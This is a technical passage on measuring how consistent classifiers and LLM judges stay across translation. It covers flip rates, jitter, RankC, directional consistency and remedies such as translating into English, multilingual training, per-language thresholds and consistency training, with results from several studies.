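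Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next token, doesn't stop its verdicts from changing between identical runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four language models compare each pair of chatbot answers ten times at temperature zero under identical conditions. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was about 5% across all comparisons but about 40% across those where its verdict changed at least once, so its instability was concentrated in close decisions.

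These flips mostly cancelled out in the totals. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the same few chatbots as the best in all ten runs. The second detector in the running example also had many individual flips but a constant F1. If its jitter were 6%, the round trip might have had no effect on it.

Weng and colleagues therefore subtract jitter from the flip rate:

excess flip rate = flip rate − jitter

Jitter, estimated by running each judge three times on the same input and counting how often pairs of runs disagreed, ranged from 0.7% to 6.8%. With the reworded policies, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku about 4.3%. Subtracting each judge's jitter (6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.7% for Haiku) leaves 1.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, which could be due to chance, and 3.6 for Haiku. Haiku therefore appears more sensitive to the rewording, even though it changed fewer verdicts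 overall.

Kappa does not make this correction. If all of the second detector's 6% flip rate were jitter, its kappa would still be 0.67, and a reader could mistake ordinary instability for damage from translation.

The subtraction works on average but can miss real effects on unstable texts. For example, if a model flags an insulting text in half of its runs, two runs on the original disagree 50% of the time. If translation removes the insult and the model never flags the new version, a run on the original and a run on the translation also disagree 50% of the time. The excess disagreement is zero, even though translation eliminated every flag. Comparing how often the model flags each version over several runs would reveal the change.

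Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Weng and colleagues found that going from three runs to six changed their jitter estimates by no more than 0.4 percentage points. In a round-trip test, a language model used as the translator can be a second source of variation. Scoring one translation several times measures the detector's jitter, and scoring several translations of the same text shows how much of the variation comes from the translator.

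### A case: the same rules in Korean and English

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, November 2026) shows how these measures work together. Six inexpensive language models judged emotional-support conversations against 12 criteria, such as whether the helper asks about the client's situation before giving advice. The possible verdicts were "met", "violated" and "not applicable". The researchers changed only the language of the criteria, so the study tests translated instructions rather than translated texts.

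Models from different companies agreed less when the criteria were in Korean. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.687, compared with 0.745 in English, a difference of 0.058 (95% interval 0.045 to 0.072). This kappa compares different models using the same language. The language flip rate, which measures one model's consistency between languages, is how often the model gave different verdicts under the Korean and English versions of a criterion. The rate was 10.8% for plain affirmative criteria and 15.0% to 15.7% for those with negations, conditions or exceptions.

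Han and Kim also ran some requests three times, but they report the consistency of those runs as Fleiss's kappa, which a reader can't subtract from a flip rate. Kappa still sets an upper limit on jitter. With three possible verdicts, chance agreement is at least one-third, so the disagreement between runs is at most (1 − κ) × 2/3. The last column below applies this formula.

| Model | Language flips | Fleiss's kappa over three runs | Highest possible jitter |
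|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7.9% | 0.971 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 12.7% | 0.855 | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 0.951 | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2% | 0.896 | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15.4% | 0.937 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.9% | 0.738 | 17.5% |

GPT-5.4 nano has the most language flips, but jitter could explain most of them. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, language probably accounts for at least 11 of the 15.4 points. The comparison is rough because the repeated runs covered only 36 of the constructed test conversations.

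The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether the Korean or the English criteria led to better verdicts. Claude wrote the criteria and translated the conversations, which may have favoured the two Claude models. The researchers could still detect some errors without labels by using two forms of each criterion with the same meaning, one affirmative and one negated. If a model gives different verdicts for the two forms, at least one verdict must be wrong.

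This happened in 14.1% of cases with Korean criteria and 12.1% with English ones. At least one of the two verdicts in each flip must be wrong, so the models got at least 7% of verdicts wrong on the Korean pairs and 6% on the English ones. In one case Claude Haiku correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised the conversation at the end, then returned "violated" for a Korean rule that forbids ending without a summary. The true error rates may be much higher, because a model that misjudges both forms produces no flip.

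## Can a consistency score be separated from accuracy?

Consistency and accuracy can only partly be separated. A classifier that labels every text correctly before and after translation is also perfectly consistent, but a perfectly consistent classifier can repeat the same mistakes. Researchers have proposed several scores to measure consistency on its own, mostly for language models that answer factual questions. For a two-class detector, most of these scores either rescale the agreement rate or mix it with accuracy.

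### How far accuracy determines agreement

Suppose a detector has an accuracy of a on the original texts and b on the round-trip versions, and translation leaves the correct labels unchanged. Let w be the share of texts it gets wrong in both versions. With two classes, a verdict flips exactly when one of the two versions is wrong, so the flip rate is (1 − a) + (1 − b) − 2w. Subtracting this from 1 gives:

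agreement = a + b − 1 + 2w

If the accuracies stay fixed, a detector can therefore become more consistent only by making more of its mistakes on the same texts. The share w cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, and it cannot be less than 0 or less than 1 − a − b. Putting these limits into the formula gives:

|a + b − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|

In the running example, accuracy falls from 0.96 to 0.945, so agreement must be between 0.905 and 0.985. The detector gets 3.5% of the texts wrong in both versions, so its agreement is 0.905 + 2 × 0.035 = 0.975.

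The range of possible agreement rates is narrow for accurate detectors. If accuracy is 99% on both versions of the text, agreement is at least 98%. If accuracy is 60% on both, agreement can be anywhere from 20% to 100%, so an agreement rate adds more information beyond accuracy for a weak detector.

A tester can narrow the range by applying the same limits to each class. The detector in the example recognises 80 of 100 positive texts before round-trip translation and 60 after, so at most 80 verdicts on these texts can match. It correctly classifies 880 of the 900 harmless texts before and 885 after, so at most 895 verdicts can match there. The upper limit for the whole set is 975 out of 1,000, which equals the observed agreement. The detector was therefore as consistent as its error rates allowed, even though it lost a quarter of its true positives.

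With three or more classes, two wrong predictions can differ, so the lower limit becomes a + b − 1, or zero if that is negative. The upper limit stays the same.

### Scores based on rankings

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, introduced RankC to measure consistency "independently from accuracy". They gave language models unfinished statements about facts such as the capital of China, with about ten possible completions each, and ranked the completions by the probability each model assigned to them. RankC compares the rankings for the same statement in two languages:

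score = Σ w_j × P@j, with w_j = e^(N−j) / Σ_k e^(N−k)

N is the number of options, and P@j is the share of the top j options that the two rankings have in common. The weights w_j fall by a factor of about 2.7 at each step, so the top of the ranking counts most.

For example, suppose a topic classifier ranks three classes in the order sport, health, travel. The overlaps in the top one, top two and top three classes have weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the order after translation is sport, travel, health, the top class matches, the top two share one class out of two, and the top three match because there are only three classes. The score is 0.665 + 0.245 × 0.5 + 0.090 = 0.88. If sport and health swap places instead, the predicted class changes and the score is 0.33.

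With two classes, the top two options always match, so the average score over all texts is:

RankC = 0.269 + 0.731 × agreement

A detector that reverses every verdict has a RankC of 0.27, and one that decides each verdict by coin toss scores about 0.63. Random rankings score about 0.38 with four options and 0.16 with ten, so RankC values from tests with different numbers of options are not comparable.

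RankC is independent of accuracy only in the sense that its formula doesn't use the correct answers. A perfectly accurate model must score 1 when there are two options. With ten options it must score at least 0.79, because its top choices match across languages even if the rest of the order changes. Qi and colleagues report some evidence that accuracy and RankC can vary separately. Across four sizes of the BLOOM model, accuracy ranged from about 21% to 26%, while average RankC varied by only two points. But that range of accuracy is small, and all four models were weak.

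A model's consistency score can rise while its accuracy falls. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a method that adjusts a model's internal representations to bring other languages closer to English. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the method raised the Aya model's RankC, a consistency score, by 26.5 points and lowered its accuracy by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing. The model had begun to choose the same option letter nearly every time, which Qi, Wang and colleagues call degenerate consistency.

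Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, use a rank correlation instead. They rank the options for each question, join the ranks from all questions into one list per language, and compute Spearman's correlation between the lists. With two classes, this equals 2 × agreement − 1, which is PABAK. Total disagreement scores −1, so the scale has no artificial floor, but the score contains no more information than the agreement rate.

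Both ranking scores also don't account for the detector's threshold, because they depend only on which class has the higher probability. If a detector flags texts whose "toxic" probability is above 0.80 and a text's probability falls from 0.85 to 0.75, the detector no longer flags it, but "toxic" still ranks above "harmless".

A tester could instead rank all the texts by score before and after the round trip and correlate the two rankings. Like AUROC, this correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss changes in which texts are flagged. In the earlier example where every text lost 0.20, the correlation would be 1 even though F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.75.

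### Scores that count only correct answers

Some researchers exclude shared mistakes by requiring both answers to be correct. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, divide the number of facts a model recalls correctly in both languages by the number it recalls correctly in at least one. They describe this as stricter than agreement alone. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) also measures the overlap between correct answers but cites the paper that introduced RankC, so the citation alone does not show which formula was used.

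This overlap rises with accuracy even if the mistakes in the two versions are unrelated. A classifier that is right half the time in each version would have an overlap of 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, while one that is right 90% of the time would have 0.81 / 0.99 = 0.82. Although the overlap counts only correct answers, a useless detector can still get a perfect score. One that never flags anything is right about the same 900 harmless texts in both versions, so its overlap is 1.

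In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) use directional consistency, the share of a model's correct English verdicts that are also correct in another language. They chose it because an ordinary agreement score would give a high score to a model that is uniformly wrong in both languages. Agreement can also be meaningless because of a software fault. One model's tokenizer discarded non-Latin script without warning, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt was empty. If the researchers had not found the fault before running the tests, the model's verdicts in those languages would have matched perfectly.

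For a round trip, directional consistency is the share of correct verdicts that stay correct. It is one minus the rate that Lent measured for topic classifiers, and Lim and colleagues call it positive transfer. The detector in the running example classifies 960 texts correctly before the trip and 940 of those correctly afterwards, so its directional consistency is 97.9%. For the positive texts alone, the counts are 80 and 60, so it is only 75%. The overall figure hides this loss because it also includes the 880 harmless texts whose verdicts stayed correct.

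The table shows the scores for the three detectors from the previous section. One loses 25 flags, one loses 30 and gains 30 others, and one never flags anything.

| | Loses flags | Exchanges flags | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 before and after | 0.80, 0.686 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0, 0 |
| Agreement | 97.5% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Agreement possible with these accuracies | 90.5% to 98.5% | 92% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
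| RankC | 0.982 | 0.956 | 1 |
| Rank correlation of the options | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Overlap of correct verdicts | 0.974 | 0.939 | 1 |
| Directional consistency, all texts | 97.9% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Directional consistency, positive texts | 75.0% | 81.3% | undefined |

Every consistency score calculated on all the texts ranks the useless detector first and the one with the stable F1 last. Only directional consistency on the positive texts ranks the detector that exchanges flags above the one that loses them. This score can still mislead because it ignores positive texts that the detector flags only after translation. If a detector lost 20 of its 80 true positives and flagged the 20 positives it had previously missed, its F1 could stay at 0.80, but its directional consistency on positives would be 75%, the same as for the detector whose F1 fell.

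Directional consistency also depends on accuracy. Ahmad and colleagues asked eight language models to judge claims as true or false in eight languages, and scored them on 750 claims. On average, 84.3% of the correct English verdicts were also correct in the other language, where overall accuracy was 72.7%. If a model's verdicts in the two languages were unrelated, its directional consistency would equal its accuracy in the other language. Only the part above roughly 73% is therefore evidence that being right in English makes a model more likely to be right elsewhere. The two measures also rank the eight models in the same order, except that Mistral-24B and Llama-70B swap places.

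These figures probably understate what a user with a fixed threshold would lose. The researchers set a separate threshold for each language at its median score, so that about half the claims count as true. This compensates for a language in which all the scores are lower. A detector that applied its English threshold to every language would not make this correction.

### Comparing answers with the same correctness

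*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* tests whether a new method makes a model more consistent than its gain in accuracy would explain. In it, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) divide pairs of answers to the same question in two languages into three groups: both correct, one correct, and both wrong. They measure how often the answers match in each group under the old method, then apply those rates to the new method's mix of groups to calculate the consistency expected if only accuracy had changed.

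For example, suppose that under the old method both answers are correct in 40% of pairs, one is correct in 20%, and both are wrong in 40%. Pairs with two correct answers always match, pairs with one never match, and pairs with none match 30% of the time, so overall consistency is 40 + 0 + 12 = 52%. If the new method raises the share of fully correct pairs to 60% and lowers the share of fully wrong pairs to 20%, expected consistency at the same match rates is 60 + 0 + 6 = 66%. If observed consistency is 70%, accuracy accounts for 14 of the 18 points gained, and the other 4 are unexplained.

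The study used factual questions in 13 languages. The baseline, answering directly in the language of the question, had a consistency of 49.8%. The alternatives let the model reason in one or more languages before answering.

| Method | Observed consistency | Expected from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in the language of the question | 58.5% | 56.8% |
| Reasoning in a language the model chooses | 70.8% | 66.4% |
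| Combining answers reached through a fixed set of languages | 74.1% | 68.1% |

For the most consistent method, about 18 of the 24 points gained came from higher accuracy. The remaining gains were significant for every method in two statistical tests that control for the three groups.

The remaining gains may not help users. Two correct answers should always match, and a correct answer should never match a wrong one. So if the language model that judged the answers made no mistakes, all the extra consistency would have to come from pairs in which both answers were wrong. Combining answers from a fixed set of languages could easily have this effect, because the same wrong answer may be chosen whichever language the question started in.

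For a detector with two classes, comparing expected and observed consistency gives no information. Two verdicts match 100% of the time when both are right or both are wrong, and 0% of the time when only one is right. These rates are the same for every such detector, so the expected consistency always equals the observed one. Kappa on correctness can still measure whether the mistakes overlap more than chance would produce. The comparison is useful for topics or emotions, where two wrong labels can differ.

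### Accuracy and consistency across 61 languages

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present the largest comparison of the two measures in *MuBench*. They used GPT-4o to translate 12 English benchmarks into 61 languages and measured how often a model chose the same answer in each pair of languages. They preferred this agreement rate to RankC because the order of the other options is often irrelevant when a question has one right answer. Qi, Wang and colleagues defend the full ranking, which can show changes in how a model ranks the options even when its top choice stays the same. This disagreement doesn't matter for a detector with two classes, because the top choice determines the full ranking.

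Han and colleagues found that more accurate models were generally more consistent, with exceptions. The table gives results for natural language inference, which has three classes. The last column shows agreement divided by accuracy. The researchers calculate a similar ratio for each pair of languages to remove the influence of accuracy when they compare pairs within a model.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average agreement | Agreement divided by accuracy |
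|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-1b-pt | 32.7% | 86.2% | 2.64 |
| gemma-3-4b-pt | 42.5% | 42.0% | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 74.6% | 1.07 |
| gemma-2-27b | 75.4% | 74.2% | 0.98 |
| Babel-83B | 85.3% | 85.2% | 1.00 |

The smallest model in the table has the highest agreement of any model in the study on this task, although its accuracy is no better than guessing. It probably gave nearly every example the same label. A model that ignored the text and chose one label 93% of the time would have about the same agreement. Dividing agreement by accuracy makes the problem worse because low accuracy raises the ratio. In the running example, the detector that never flags anything would also rank first, with a ratio of 1 / 0.90 = 1.11.

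The researchers suggest that low consistency points to separate internal representations for each language, while low accuracy points to missing knowledge. The small gemma model's results are a reason not to treat high consistency as a sign of shared knowledge, and GPT-4o's results suggest caution about low consistency too. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o's average agreement was 47.5%, while the tiny Qwen3-0.6B reached 64.0%. The researchers had GPT-4o follow written instructions, but took the other models' answers from the probabilities assigned to each option. A weak model may also favour an option because of a feature that survives translation, such as its length, so the higher figure need not reflect better understanding.

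### Consistency between probability distributions

All the scores so far compare choices or rankings. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define consistency through the probabilities of all possible answers. They compare the model's distribution of answers to the original prompt with the distribution from a round trip that translates the prompt into a second language, has the model answer in that language, and translates the answer back. The model is consistent for that prompt if the two distributions differ by less than a chosen limit.

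A common measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × log( p(y) / q(y) )

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y without the round trip, and q(y) is its probability with the round trip. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical. Round-trip answers are usually more spread out because the round trip involves three random steps. Under the definition, the tester can therefore raise the round-trip probabilities to some power T and rescale them to add up to 1 before comparing the distributions.

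The round trip in this definition differs from the one in a robustness test because the model reads the prompt in the second language and only its answer is translated back. A detector's verdict needs no translation, so the definition compares the detector's scores on a text and on a one-way translation of that text. The same formula could compare scores before and after an ordinary round trip.

Computing the divergence over every answer a language model could write is impractical, so Liu and colleagues use RankC in their main experiments. For a detector, the calculation is easy because there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose the threshold is 0.50. If a text's score for "toxic" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the verdict stays the same but the divergence is 0.41. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the verdict, but the divergence is below 0.001. Without the adjustment by T, the divergence can therefore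 be used to find texts that have moved close to the threshold, which the agreement rate doesn't show.

The adjustment can remove this advantage. If one text's score falls from 0.90 to 0.60, raising the new probabilities to the power of 5.4 and rescaling them restores 0.90. With two classes, some power can do this for any two scores on the same side of 0.50. The paper describes T as an adjustment for each language, but its formal definition applies to one prompt at a time and would allow a different T for each. A detector would then be perfectly consistent as long as no score crossed 0.50. Fixing one T for the whole language avoids this. A second text whose score falls from 0.90 to 0.80 needs a power of about 1.6, so no single value could restore both scores.

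For questions with open-ended answers, the researchers measured the overlap of correct answers instead, so the score again depended on accuracy. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B to be more consistent on mathematics problems in English and Chinese, its accuracy rose from 89.2% to 90.0% in English and from 83.6% to 86.8% in Chinese, and the overlap rose from 84.7% to 86.9%. If success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, the accuracy gains alone would have raised the overlap from about 75.9% to 79.2%. The observed gain of 2.2 points is smaller, so it is not evidence that consistency improved beyond the effect of higher accuracy.

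### Why report consistency at all?

Agreement scores have the practical advantage of needing no labels. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) deliberately compare predictions with each other without considering whether they are true.

Low agreement rules out high accuracy, even though high agreement does not establish it. Since w in the first formula cannot be negative, the average of the two accuracies is at most (1 + agreement) / 2. If 20% of the verdicts on a set of unlabelled Hausa messages flip after a round trip, average accuracy over the two versions is at most 90%, provided translation preserved the labels. At 97.5% agreement, the limit is 98.75%, which rules out very little.

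Consistency also matters to the people whose messages a detector classifies. Qi and colleagues want users to have a similar experience in every language, and Diskind and colleagues argue that predictable behaviour is valuable to the applications built on a model. The detector that exchanges flags has the same F1 before and after the round trip, but 60 of its 1,000 verdicts change when the messages are translated. Its stable F1 does not help someone whose harmless message it blocks only after translation.

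Large differences in accuracy between languages can be hard for users to notice. Ahmad and colleagues found that Llama-3B judged claims with an AUROC of 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to guessing. They point out that users cannot detect the problem from an answer alone, and someone who asks only in Arabic has no English verdict for comparison.

Some differences between languages are legitimate, however. Qi, Wang and colleagues give the example of whether to tip in a restaurant, where the usual answer is yes if the question is in English and no if it is in Japanese. The same problem could arise in detecting offensive language, when a gesture or nickname is insulting in only one culture. In a one-way test, a changed label on such a text may be correct. A round trip largely avoids the problem because the detector classifies both versions in the same language.

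## What reduces the loss?

The best-supported remedy is to train a detector on labelled texts in the languages it will be used on. When no such texts are available, machine-translating the input into English first often helps, though it helps least where translation is poor. Adding round-trip translations to the training data has had mixed results. Setting a separate threshold for each language can fix only one kind of loss. Training a detector to give equal outputs across translations can raise consistency much more than accuracy.

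### Translating everything into English

An English toxicity classifier can handle Thai comments if a machine translates them first. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compares this approach with classifiers that read the original text, using posts and comments that people wrote in 17 languages. For each language, the researchers tested several translators with several English classifiers and compared the pair with the highest AUROC to the best classifier for the original text.

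In 13 of 16 languages, translation outperformed classifiers trained on data unlike the test texts. Compared with classifiers trained on matching data, it did better in three of seven languages, tied in two and did worse in two. The table gives the AUROC for ten of the languages.

| Language | Original text, classifier trained on other data | English translation | Original text, classifier trained on matching data |
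|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | – | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kannada | 0.42 | 0.45 | – |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | 0.79 | – |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 | – |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 | – |

Four of translation's 13 wins, in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, mean little because its AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. These four test sets come from the same collection as the Hindi one, where both scores were also below 0.5, so the problem may be in the data. If the labels were reversed, all four wins would become losses. Without these languages, translation won in nine of 12.

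The comparison also favours translation because the researchers used test results to pick the best of many classifier-translator pairs. When they fixed the classifier and varied only the translator, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

The researchers compared one English classifier on translations with one multilingual classifier on the original texts. Translation helped more in languages with more web text and in those with better estimated translation quality, so it tends to help least in the languages with the fewest alternatives. Translation quality also seemed to matter in Taylor and Robert's Chichewa study, where classifiers did better on human translations than on machine ones.

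Language models used as translators also refused some toxic texts. Further training on translation data lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B in every language and raised the AUROC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly well-resourced ones.

The main drawback is having to translate every text the detector checks. A text that has already made a round trip is translated yet again, which cannot restore an insult that an earlier translation removed.

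### Training on several languages

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested how well hallucination detectors carry over from English to other languages. These detectors are classifiers that decide whether a language model's answer is false. Some were small networks whose input was the language model's internal values as it began to answer. The questions included 2,500 about capitals, which GPT-4o mini had translated from English into four other languages.

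The table gives the AUROC on the capitals questions for one type of detector, averaged over four language models. The English-only column is calculated from the relative losses in the paper.

| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on English only | Trained on all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
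| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The English-only detectors performed close to chance in Urdu. Training on all five languages together recovered most of the loss, but it did no better than training on the test language alone. Its advantage is that one detector can serve all five languages. It still needs labelled examples in each of them, and the experiment doesn't show how well the detector would work in a language outside those five.

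Pooling helped less on science and mathematics questions, where the AUROC in Bengali was 19% below the English level after English-only training and 17% below it after pooled training. Both results may transfer poorly to ordinary detectors, which read only the text.

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to avoid collecting data in every language. Their guard is built on XLM-R, which was pretrained on 100 languages. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100, averaged XLM-R's internal representations for each language, and sorted the languages into eight groups by similarity. They chose one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 in total, and trained the guard on about 30,000 English examples and their machine translations into the other 12.

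The larger version of the guard averaged an F1 of 0.863 in English across six test sets. In 11 low-resource languages it had not been trained on, the average was 0.848, ranging from 0.826 in Icelandic to 0.863 in Javanese. These averages probably understate the loss because three of the test sets (HarmBench, StrongReject and RedTeam-2k) contain only harmful requests, so a guard that flagged everything would score a perfect F1 on them. On the Aegis test set, which has both safe and unsafe texts, F1 was 0.852 in English and averaged 0.813 in the 11 languages.

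Training on a related language can work almost as well as training on the test language. On Assamese, a guard trained only on Hindi had an F1 of 0.839, compared with 0.847 for one trained on Assamese. On Sindhi, the Hindi-trained guard did slightly better than the Sindhi-trained one (0.861 against 0.856). The choice of training language still mattered. Across 15 Indian languages, the Hindi-trained guard had an average F1 of 0.856, while the Sindhi-trained one averaged only 0.780.

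The main tests cover only the 13 training languages and 11 others, so the claim that the guard covers 100 languages rests mostly on XLM-R's original training. Most of the non-English test texts were machine-translated, like the training texts, so the guard may do worse on text originally written in those languages. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection labelled according to regional norms, the larger version scored only 0.568.

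### Training on translated texts

Training a detector on round-trip translations may make it rely less on wording that translation removes. Artetxe and colleagues found that such training raised accuracy much more on translated text than on native text, which suggests that it mainly adapts a model to translated input.

Adding round-trip texts to the training data also made detectors of machine-generated text more robust to round-trip translation in *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2024). Average AUROC rose from 0.907 to 0.939 on texts from the same translation system and from 0.906 to 0.923 on texts from another, but fell from 0.937 to 0.928 on unaltered texts.

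A year later, Macko, Moro and Srba (2025), in *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, trained detectors on a broader mixture of texts. The mixture combined news and social media posts in many languages with about 120,000 machine-generated texts altered by round-trip translation, paraphrasing or word replacement. The table compares the AUROC of two detectors, both built on mDeBERTa. The standard version was trained without the altered texts.

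| Test texts | Standard training | Broader training |
|---|---|---|
| News, similar to the training data | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Social media, similar to the training data | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| SemEval, mostly unfamiliar | 0.831 | 0.867 |
| MIX, mostly unfamiliar | 0.550 | 0.667 |

Broader training improved results on unfamiliar texts but lowered them by two points on familiar social media posts. The broader training set also included more human texts, so the table doesn't show how much the altered texts contributed, or how much of that came from the round-trip ones. None of the four test sets was designed to measure round-trip loss. The choice of model mattered more than the training mixture on MIX, where a detector built on the much larger Gemma-2-9b reached 0.890 after the same training.

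Both studies altered only machine-written texts for training, so their detectors, like those in *DetectRL-X*, may partly have relied on traces of translation.

For other tasks, round-trip training data has often helped little. In *Accenture at CheckThat! 2023*, Tran, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023) used it to train classifiers that separate subjective from objective sentences in news articles. Their Arabic training set had 905 objective sentences but only 280 subjective ones, so they added round-trip versions of the subjective sentences. Macro-F1 rose from 0.737 without the additions to 0.755 with one version of each sentence, then fell to 0.744 with two versions and 0.725 with three.

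The initial gain came mainly from recognising six more of the 82 subjective test sentences, which could be chance. The researchers suggest that the later versions hurt performance because longer translation routes made subjective sentences sound more objective. If so, the added texts had labels that no longer fitted them. The class balance may also have contributed, because with three versions there were 1,120 subjective sentences and 905 objective ones.

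In *Data Augmentation through Back-Translation for Stereotypes and Irony Detection*, Bourgeade, Casola and colleagues (2024) controlled for class balance by adding either round-trip translations or plain copies of the positive texts until both classes were the same size. The table gives macro-F1 with English as the pivot language.

| Task | No additions | Plain copies | Round-trip versions |
|---|---|---|---|
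| Irony, French | 59.7% | 64.7% | 64.0% |
| Irony, Italian | 68.2% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Stereotypes, French | 68.1% | 67.4% | 55.7% |
| Stereotypes, Italian | 75.4% | 75.0% | 74.3% |

Only French irony detection improved, and plain copies helped slightly more than round-trip translations, so the gain probably came from balancing the classes. For French stereotype detection, round-trip translations lowered macro-F1 by 12 points.

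Bad translations don't fully explain these results. The researchers checked samples of 50 texts and found that 16% to 44% of the round-trip versions were unfaithful to the original, depending on the task and languages. The rate was highest for Italian stereotypes translated through Arabic, yet those translations gave the best macro-F1 of any round-trip condition for that task (76.0%). French stereotypes translated through English gave the worst result, although only 18% of the sampled translations were unfaithful.

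### Setting a threshold for each language

A new threshold can correct for a shift in scores, but it can't help when the scores no longer separate positive from negative texts. If the AUROC is the same in two languages but F1 is lower in one, a separate threshold for that language may recover much of the difference. If the AUROC has fallen to about 0.5, as it did for the English-trained hallucination detectors in Urdu, no threshold will make the detector useful.

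Most errors in the *HaloGuard* results for Hindi were false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce these, but the number of harmful prompts it would miss depends on how much the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap, which the published error rates do not show.

Macko, Moro and Srba's results also show that a threshold can suit one collection and not another. They chose one threshold per detector, based on average macro-F1 over all four test sets. At its threshold, the Gemma detector flagged 3.8% of human texts in the news set and 22.2% in MIX. If the rates differed similarly between languages, a single threshold would be unfair to people who write in some of them. They did not set thresholds by language, so their results don't show how much F1 doing so would recover.

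Separate thresholds take little compute to run, but setting them requires labelled texts in each language. Suppose a developer wants to flag no more than 1% of harmless texts. With 100 harmless examples, the threshold depends on a single text. Even with 1,000, a threshold that flags 1% of the sample could easily flag from 0.4% to 1.6% of harmless texts in use.

A developer without labels could flag the same share of texts in every language, much as Ahmad and colleagues did when they set each language's threshold at its median score. This works only if positive texts are equally common in every language. If 10% of English messages but only 2% of Hausa messages are toxic, and the developer flags the top 10% in each language, at least four-fifths of the Hausa flags would be false alarms.

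A more basic limitation of language-specific thresholds is that an English text translated into Finnish and back is still in English, so the detector would apply the English threshold to it. In the earlier example where every text's score fell by 0.20, a threshold of 0.30 restored a perfect F1 on the round-trip texts. On the untranslated originals, the same threshold would wrongly flag two of the five negative texts and lower F1 from 1.00 to 0.83. The developer would have to know which texts had been translated, or accept a single threshold as a compromise between the two groups.

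### Training for equal outputs

Consistency training penalises a model for giving different outputs for the same content in different languages. Qi, Wang and colleagues compared several methods on multiple-choice and fill-in questions. The most reliable, developed by Liu, Qi and colleagues, trains a model to rank the possible answers in the same order in every language, without using the correct answers.

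The table shows the change in consistency, measured by RankC, and then the change in accuracy, both in percentage points, after training on all available languages together.

| Questions | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 3 | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | +15.6, +15.0 | +20.4, +19.6 | +12.9, +12.6 |
| Common sense | +10.1, +5.2 | +15.8, +5.8 | +7.5, +2.6 |
| Academic subjects | +8.9, +2.5 | +11.6, +0.8 | +9.0, +0.9 |

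Accuracy rose almost as much as consistency on factual questions but hardly rose on academic ones. With other methods, accuracy sometimes fell. Using the English answer as the reference for other languages raised Gemma 3's consistency on academic questions by 5.3 points but lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points. Another method trained each model towards the most common answer across languages. The gains were small, and that answer was right only 39% to 60% of the time.

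The improvements also depended on the training questions. Training on factual questions had little effect on consistency or accuracy for academic subjects, so consistency training on news articles may not carry over to chat messages.

These were question-answering tests, so they don't show whether a detector's F1 would rise. The running example, in which a detector's F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.686, shows why it might not. Consistency training could bring agreement to 100% by teaching the detector to keep its original flags after translation, which would raise F1 on the translations to 0.80. It could also reach 100% by teaching the detector to drop from the originals the flags it loses after translation, which would lower F1 on the originals to 0.686.

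Training on labelled originals makes the better outcome more likely, because dropping a correct flag then counts as an error. Bourgeade and colleagues describe an earlier method by Xie and colleagues that combines ordinary training on a small labelled set with a penalty for different outputs on an unlabelled text and its round-trip version. The penalty is appropriate only if translation preserves the label. If translation turns an insult into mild criticism, the method still trains the detector to treat the two alike.

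### Comparing the remedies

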